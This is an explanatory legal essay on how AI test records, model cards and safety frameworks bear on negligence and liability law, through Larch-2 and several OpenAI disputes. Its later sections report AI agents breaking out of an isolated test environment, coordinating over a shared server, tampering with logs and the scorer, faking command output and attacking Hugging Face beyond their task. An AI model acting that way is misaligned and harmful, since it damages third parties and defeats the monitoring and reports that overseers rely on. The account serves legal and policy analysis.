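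American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Learned Hand was a federal appeals judge, and the case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is at fault if

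B < P × L

Suppose Larch could have repaired Larch-2's privacy fault for $50,000. Without the repair, the fault had a 2% chance of contributing to an injury that would cost the victim $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000, so Larch should have made the repair. If the repair would have prevented only a third of that loss, its benefit would have been about $33,000, and Larch could reasonably have argued for looking for a cheaper repair.

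A test record helps with only part of the Hand formula. The 8% violation rate on privacy affects the probability of harm (P), but so do the number of people who ask such questions and the share who act on the answers. The record contains almost nothing about the size of the loss (L). Estimates of the burden of precautions (B) are more likely to be in engineers' messages and the minutes of the release decision, which is one reason lawyers ask for those as well as the scores. Courts rarely have good numbers for all three, and Hand offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer.

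Hand had dealt with the role of common practice 15 years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 lost two of the barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because the crew's own radios did not work. Hand held that it was not a sufficient defence that most of the business had not yet adopted radios, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and courts must in the end decide what care requires.

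Hand found that "there was no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some tugs had them and others did not. He held that the firms that thought the device necessary were right and the others "too slack". His remarks about an entire industry falling short therefore went further than the case needed, though lawyers often cite the case as one in which a firm followed its industry's custom and still lost.

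AI testing practice is similarly mixed. If some leading developers test long conversations and Larch does not, Larch cannot defend itself merely by naming others that don't. But Hand stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The argument that every careful developer should run a particular test would be weaker if the test were expensive and had a high error rate. Hand also did not dismiss custom altogether. In Carroll Towing, he left open whether custom should decide if an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

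### Standards in technology cases

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined 107 reported decisions that discuss industry standards, in disputes over products such as ladders, forklifts and cars. They found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case and that breaching one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts mostly treat standards as evidence, and the parties often dispute whether the jury should hear it.

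The sample is small, mixes states with different rules, and leaves out unreported cases. Hurwitz and Lu describe it as a source of recurring questions and not a basis for firm conclusions. They also disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey and of the part on AI from an outline and case summaries, and that Hurwitz then revised it. Some errors remain. One footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, but Hand's opinion does not contain it, and another footnote merges two unrelated cases. Individual cases cited in the article therefore need checking before anyone relies on them. The main finding is more reliable, because it agrees with Hand's opinion and with the general account of US law by van der Merwe and colleagues.

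Hurwitz and Lu classify model cards, system cards and reports of adversarial tests as "quasi-standard forms". Engineering standards for ladders or electrical equipment usually come from a committee and reflect years of accidents. A model card is a company's own document about a new technology, so a court has less reason to assume that it reflects what competent engineers do. AILuminate is closer to a traditional standard because a working group agreed on its hazards, but an opponent could point out that the group included people from the companies being tested. In at least some of the surveyed cases, parties disputed whether a committee was broad enough for its standard to represent a consensus.

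Other scholars expect private standards to matter more. *Private Standards as Swords and Shields for Autonomous Vehicles* (Avraham, 2026) reviews an article on self-driving cars by the law professor Gary Marchant, who argues that private technical standards will quietly become the real baseline for liability because there may be no human driver to blame and no detailed regulation to apply. The two views are partly compatible, since a standard without formal authority can still supply the questions that expert witnesses ask and the comparisons that jurors remember. They differ over how readily a court would let a developer rest its case on the standard, and too few AI cases have been decided to settle that.

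Compliance can still help a defendant in other ways. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts generally treat it as a reason not to award punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish especially bad conduct. A company that followed its internal safety policy can cite this as evidence of care, but if it ignored the policy, the other side can use the policy as the standard for judging its conduct.

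A good test record may be useless in some product liability cases. Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful its maker was. Pennsylvania courts therefore exclude evidence that a product's design complied with industry standards, while California courts admit it for limited purposes. The law is also unsettled on whether an AI model that a company runs on its own servers and constantly updates is a product or a service.

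### One model card in court

Suppose a man asks Larch-2 how to read his former partner's messages without her noticing, and it tells him. He uses the messages to find her new address and injures her. She sues Larch for negligence, and Larch's lawyers offer as evidence the model card, which lists "safe responses: 98%".

Hurwitz and Lu list seven questions that courts tend to ask about a standard. The first is which kind of liability is at issue, here negligence, and the second is what the standard is meant to prove. Larch would use the row as evidence that it took care. The injured woman would use the underlying log, which shows an 8% violation rate on privacy, as evidence that Larch knew of the danger. If Larch denied that a repair had been possible, she could point to Larch-3, which answered every prompt without a violation. A business customer might use the same row to argue that Larch's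 advertising was misleading. A judge could allow some of these uses and refuse others.

The court would then consider whether the test fits the defendant and the risk. Only 100 of the suite's 1,000 prompts were about privacy, so the 98% mostly concerns other hazards. The fit would be worse if the man had used another firm's dating app, built on Larch-2 with its own system prompt. Many of the disputes in the survey were over this kind of mismatch. For example, courts disagreed about whether workplace safety rules, which regulators write for employers, are relevant to a manufacturer's duties.

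Because models and tests change quickly, both sides would need the exact model version and the test dates. A standard published after the injury usually cannot show what Larch knew when it released Larch-2, although it may show that a precaution was feasible. US evidence rules make a similar distinction for repairs made after an injury. The woman could not use Larch-3 to prove that Larch was negligent, because allowing that would discourage firms from fixing faults, but she could use it to prove feasibility if Larch disputed it.

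Finally, an expert witness has to explain the score. Testimony that only asserted that 98% is a good result would be easy to attack, and the judge might exclude it. A better expert would explain why the suite is a suitable measure, how often the evaluator model makes mistakes, and what single-prompt tests show about the conversation that led to the injury. Judges can also exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, and a percentage might mislead jurors because it looks like an exam mark. Hurwitz and Lu compare this problem to the arrival of X-rays in the 1890s, when doctors feared that jurors would trust the images too much. Courts admitted the images but required experts to authenticate and interpret them.

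On these facts, the published card helps Larch little, and the log is strong evidence for the injured woman. If Larch had repaired the fault before release, the same log would have been its best evidence of care.

Suppose Larch had also broken a law that required it to publish a card. Breaking a safety statute can establish fault by itself, but generally only if the legislature meant to protect people like the victim from that type of harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that treating a patient without a licence did not in itself prove that the treatment was negligent. A court might treat a missing card similarly. The woman would have to show how its absence contributed to her injury, which would be difficult because she had probably never thought of reading it.

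### What five laws require

The table compares the European Union's rules for general-purpose models with four US state laws. None of these laws requires developers to run a particular test suite.

| Law | Tests and records | Publication | Main enforcer | What compliance earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation with test results; adversarial tests for models with systemic risk | Summary of training data | European Commission | Presumption of conformity for following approved European standards |
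| California, SB 53 | Risk assessments under the developer's own framework | Framework; summary of assessments and results for each new model | Attorney general | No presumption |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Attorney general, with a new state office | No presumption |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | No general duty to test; state can demand performance measures and known limits | No general duty for developers | Attorney general | Defence for firms that find their own violations |
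| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No duty to test; documentation for business customers; records kept for three years | No public card | Attorney general | No presumption; chance to cure a violation |

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required most developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU to keep technical documentation that covers how they tested the model and what they found. They must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, but need not publish it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

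The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, sets out more specific steps for meeting these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each covered model, with the model's test results and the reasons for considering its risk acceptable. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under it into account when setting fines. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

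Article 40 offers stronger protection. A model that conforms with harmonised standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements those standards cover. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal lists them. A grade of Good from AILuminate therefore creates no presumption, however useful it is as evidence. In a claim for damages, presumed conformity with the Act does not establish that the developer took reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu point out that its effect there depends on each member state's law.

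The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also makes test records more important in such claims. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person presents a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Losing or withholding a test log could therefore damage a developer's defence more than a bad test result would.

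The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Its first major cases may concern internal tests. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

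The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. The answer matters for test records in general. If the exemption covers a developer's internal tests, the Commission might have little power over runs in which the developer has switched off the product's safeguards, as OpenAI had when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

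### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card. If they redact anything, they must keep the full version for five years.

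The law makes some promises in system cards enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework. But the company chooses the tests and thresholds in that framework, and the law does not require an outside audit. The law also covers only disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it would not apply to a fault like Larch-2's.

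New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced much of that version with requirements close to California's. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

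The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through user feedback or adversarial testing. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework such as NIST's. The Act also presumes that a firm took the required care unless the state proves otherwise. These protections apply when the attorney general brings a case under the Act, so they would not stop an injured person from suing Larch for ordinary negligence. Most of the bans require intent, so a merely careless developer would seldom need these protections.

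Colorado has moved away from rewarding the use of standards. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers who met the act's specific duties would have been presumed to have taken that care, and firms that found and cured a violation while following a recognised framework would have had a further defence. The legislature repealed the act before those duties took effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and the new duties begin on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, official summary, 2026).

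The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must give their business customers a document much like a model card, setting out the technology's intended uses, training data, known limits and instructions for human review. They must also keep records of versions and changes for at least three years. But the law does not require them to run any tests, and because they have to disclose only the limits they know about, a developer that tests less has less to disclose. The law also leaves out most general chatbots, as long as nobody markets them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way.

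Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 firms will get 60 days to cure a violation if it can be cured. It is uncertain when enforcement will start. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

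The law firm Goodwin expects businesses to keep using AI governance standards under Colorado's new law to show that they took reasonable care (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC objects that the state removed important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care itself (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Both may be right, since firms can still use the standards as evidence, but following them no longer brings a statutory presumption.

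As a result, following the same voluntary framework can bring more legal protection in one state than in another, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations* describes. The paper also reports that several pending liability bills copy the Texas approach. Congress could still override some or all of these state laws, as the Trump administration has urged.

### Whether testing should earn protection

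Because a test log can help an injured person to sue, developers have some reason to test less. A safe harbour, a rule that protects firms meeting certain conditions, could reduce that problem. Developers would know in advance which tests count and could budget for them, and insurers would have a clearer basis for setting prices. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI companies want standards both as a guide to regulation and as protection against lawsuits.

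That certainty could benefit the public too, if it led developers to look for faults they would otherwise ignore. The effect would be greatest among smaller firms, which are less likely to publish system cards and less able to pay for a long court case about what reasonable care means.

The main objection is that a safe harbour protects whatever testing the legislature specifies. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks use single prompts and test only for known risks. A developer could run the listed suite, file the result and do no further testing. Legislatures also amend laws slowly, while models can saturate a test within months. If the listed tests became too easy, a court could no longer apply Hand's principle that a whole industry may have fallen behind.

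The common law avoids that problem because its standard changes with the available precautions. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most general and flexible legal tool for governing the developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses). He argues that negligence will largely govern the most advanced AI development as long as regulation before release remains weak. Under such a flexible standard, however, developers learn whether they tested enough only after an injury, and often years later.

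State laws differ in how strongly they protect manufacturers that meet federal requirements. Michigan once shielded makers of federally approved drugs from nearly all product liability claims, but it has since repealed that law. Texas has a milder rule for cars and other products, which presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question. An injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

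A legislature could write a similar rule for AI. Developers that ran recognised tests, acted on the results and kept complete records would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. An injured person could rebut that presumption by showing that the tests missed an obvious hazard or that the developer hid a bad result. Larch would not qualify, because it found an 8% violation rate on privacy and released the model unchanged. The rule would give developers less certainty than a fixed list of tests, and courts would still have to hear evidence on whether a test was adequate.

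## Lawsuits and complaints that rely on AI test records

Three disputes show how opponents use a developer's test records. All three involve OpenAI, whose unusually detailed model cards give critics plenty to cite. No court has decided any of them, so the accusations below are unproven.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam had used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, first for schoolwork and later to talk about suicidal thoughts. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the parents accuse OpenAI of negligence, a defective design, inadequate warnings and deceptive business practices. They want damages and a court order for stronger safety measures, including age checks and parental controls.

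Adam's parents rely on the model card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released after his death. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", although the company had designed the model for long conversations. They argue that these tests created an illusion of perfect safety scores and concealed the danger.

The card gives this argument some support, because OpenAI's older content test consisted mainly of single requests, and GPT-4o did much worse on the harder set of longer conversations that OpenAI introduced later. But a card from August 2025 is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI did before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI may have run other tests on the older model that it had no reason to mention in the new model's card. The harder set shows that OpenAI could test longer conversations by August 2025, but it may not have been able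 to do so 15 months earlier. The original test plans and logs would be much better evidence, and the parents can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce them.

The parents also allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google's Gemini and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing. If they can prove this, it may damage OpenAI more than any test score, because it would show that the company launched the model after its own experts had asked for more evidence.

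According to the parents, OpenAI's moderation system also flagged 377 messages in Adam's ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If the figures are right, these flags show what OpenAI's systems had detected about one particular user, whereas a test suite can show that OpenAI knew its model sometimes failed.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in a November 2025 court filing, called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it.

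If OpenAI is right about causation, the negligence claim fails however poor the tests were. The 100 referrals are weaker evidence that the chatbot behaved safely, because a chatbot that gives many good answers can also give a few very dangerous ones. Both sides may therefore be describing the same conversations accurately. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o played no part, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after Adam died.

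In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm to handle their common questions together. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how a sycophantic chatbot affects mental health. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, which matters because strict product liability applies only to products. In a similar case in Florida, a federal court let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead because they concerned specific design features. AI companies may also argue that free-speech law protects a chatbot's answers, or that they are covered by Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content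 other people post. As of May 2026, the court had not resolved these questions in the coordinated cases.

Test records could be especially important in proving a design defect. In an ordinary software case, an expert can often point to the faulty code, but nobody programs a language model's individual answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that developers cannot explain precisely why a model chooses particular words. Plaintiffs may therefore have to compare test results for versions with and without a safeguard to show that a safer design was feasible.

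### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a published promise, so it did not need an injured user.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates it High for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to get that rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level of capability, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking tests: a set of hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI acknowledged the tests' limits, including that the simulated network lacked the defences and monitoring that might disrupt a real attack.

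The model scored 90% on the web benchmark, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency. The previous model, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for a High rating, scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. If this benchmark decided the rating, that small gap determined whether the extra duties applied.

The duties come from OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the company promises not to release a High-rated model without adding safeguards. OpenAI had added some, including safety training, automated monitoring and a programme that reserves advanced capabilities for trusted users. These safeguards mainly protect against people who want to use the model for attacks.

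The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group argued OpenAI's framework also required these safeguards for models with a High cybersecurity rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place at release. Because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

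OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the card, where it had stated that the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy (indirect) tests, and that its internal safety experts agreed. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

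The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI interpreted its framework correctly, it applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because its tests could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated autonomy. The second decision may have been sound if the model scored far below the level of concern. But a company that cannot measure an ability directly should be cautious about concluding that the model lacks it. The timing also weakens OpenAI's position, because a promise gives the public little protection if the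 company can reinterpret it in the same document that announces the release.

Only the state could enforce SB 53 against OpenAI. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

California's later lawsuit concerns an attack that began in a safety test. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves they succeeded. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did.

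Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited, which the benchmark's developers had not realised. Agents given these tasks often looked for a way to cheat. Each agent was meant to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same internal server, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

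Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. METR believes they could have passed by submitting these flags. But the agents wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them worked on making the cheating look legitimate. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the logs and tamper with the scoring program.

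The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Some agents had found login credentials for the site, and on 11 July hundreds began using a malicious dataset to extract files from its servers. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

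In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found fake output that made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. These trials were small and easily noticed, but they give courts and auditors reason to doubt the accuracy of even a complete log if the tested model can interfere with it.

What OpenAI knew at the time is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not have to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026)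 credited its own security team with discovering the suspicious activity. California's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of the breach from Hugging Face. A court would need to resolve this because it bears directly on how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not settle whether OpenAI was careless. METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover how well the company's safeguards worked. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so METR could examine the June warning only briefly. The material was also far too long for people to read in full, and METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

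### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests its models. Florida had already sued in June over safeguards in ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conditions that endanger or interfere with a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

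*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the case from Headwaters Wire, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. He is asking for a court order, the surrender of profits, an end to the alleged nuisance and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

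Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has a partial answer, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the internal software server. But the test was meant to measure how well the models could carry out advanced attacks, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that they might find a flaw in their own enclosure. Several state attorneys general had objected in August, in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

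Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. ExploitGym alone involved tens of thousands of agents. Bonta says he cannot supply these details because OpenAI refused to hand over full information about the incidents.

Tests of OpenAI's released models could have revealed very little of this risk. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and companies generally publish model cards only for models they release. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Even for Sol, test results for the public product would have been a poor guide to the risk. OpenAI had reduced the model's refusals and switched off the product's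 filters against dangerous hacking to measure the most that the models could do.

The number of agents also mattered. Testing one agent at a time cannot show what 1,200 will do when they can share discoveries, and METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. To judge the danger in advance, OpenAI would have needed to test the internal model in groups and without its usual safeguards. It would also have needed evidence about the test environment, such as attempts to break out of it and records of how quickly staff responded to alerts.

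OpenAI's statement that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack could help either side. It suggests that customers had a safer system than the one that attacked Hugging Face. But it is also evidence that an effective precaution existed and OpenAI chose not to use it. OpenAI can reasonably reply that filters against hacking would have defeated the purpose of a hacking test. This does not excuse weak monitoring, because staff can watch a test closely without lowering the model's score.

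The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it anyway. In August, the company asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or under evaluation.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in response to the lawsuit that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. He added that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

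Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lends some support to his second point. The fund and three other nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI over escapes and attacks by AI agents. But under the principle in *The T.J. Hooper*, similar failures at other companies would not excuse OpenAI.

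Bonta's case is at an early stage, and no court is known to have ruled on the claims. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his 22 November newsletter, where he repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags".

### Whether lawsuits discourage candid cards

Parties to these disputes use test records as proof that the developer took care, as proof of what it knew, or as a promise it must keep. Each use gives developers a different reason to be more or less candid.

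OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by citing the tests and internal reviews described in the model card as proof of care. This kind of defence rewards companies that test thoroughly and keep detailed records. In their lawsuit, the Raines fault OpenAI for allegedly failing to test long conversations, which also gives companies a reason to test thoroughly.

Using test records to prove that a developer knew of a risk is more likely to discourage disclosure. OpenAI published a harder test that exposed GPT-4o's weaknesses, and the Raines now cite the result. Bonta cites the 80 incidents that OpenAI admitted and the company's warnings over nearly a decade about AI-powered cyberattacks. Given these cases, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish less.

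Companies that say little about their tests also face legal risks. Courts can order a company to hand over its logs, and Bonta has made OpenAI's alleged stonewalling part of his case. Frank warnings can also protect a company against claims of deception. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, for example, OpenAI stated that its tests of ordinary conversations did not reflect the real-world risks of a coding model, so a customer would struggle to argue that OpenAI had presented those scores as proof of the model's safety.

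Companies may write vaguer safety frameworks if courts and regulators treat them as promises. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on the ambiguity of its own wording, and SB 53 leaves companies largely free to decide what their frameworks require. Regulators could reduce this incentive by interpreting ambiguous terms against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. However, companies might then make promises that are clearer but weaker.

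Confidential reports to regulators would keep embarrassing results out of the newspapers, but companies would still fear lawsuits if the regulator can also sue. The figure of 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office. A legislature could limit how the state uses such reports in court, but this would make it harder to punish a company that reports serious negligence.

There is little direct evidence of how much these pressures affect what companies publish. The clearest sign that they matter comes from METR, an evaluator, which acknowledges that its investigators worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. This concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. The concern was about companies' willingness to cooperate in general, not lawsuits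 specifically.

OpenAI has continued to publish unfavourable test results since the Raines sued. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and in November it reported a decline in GPT-6.2 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. The November card came out the day after California filed its lawsuit, so OpenAI had probably written most of it before then. Any effect of that lawsuit is more likely to appear in later cards, which might publish fewer failure rates or describe failures less specifically.
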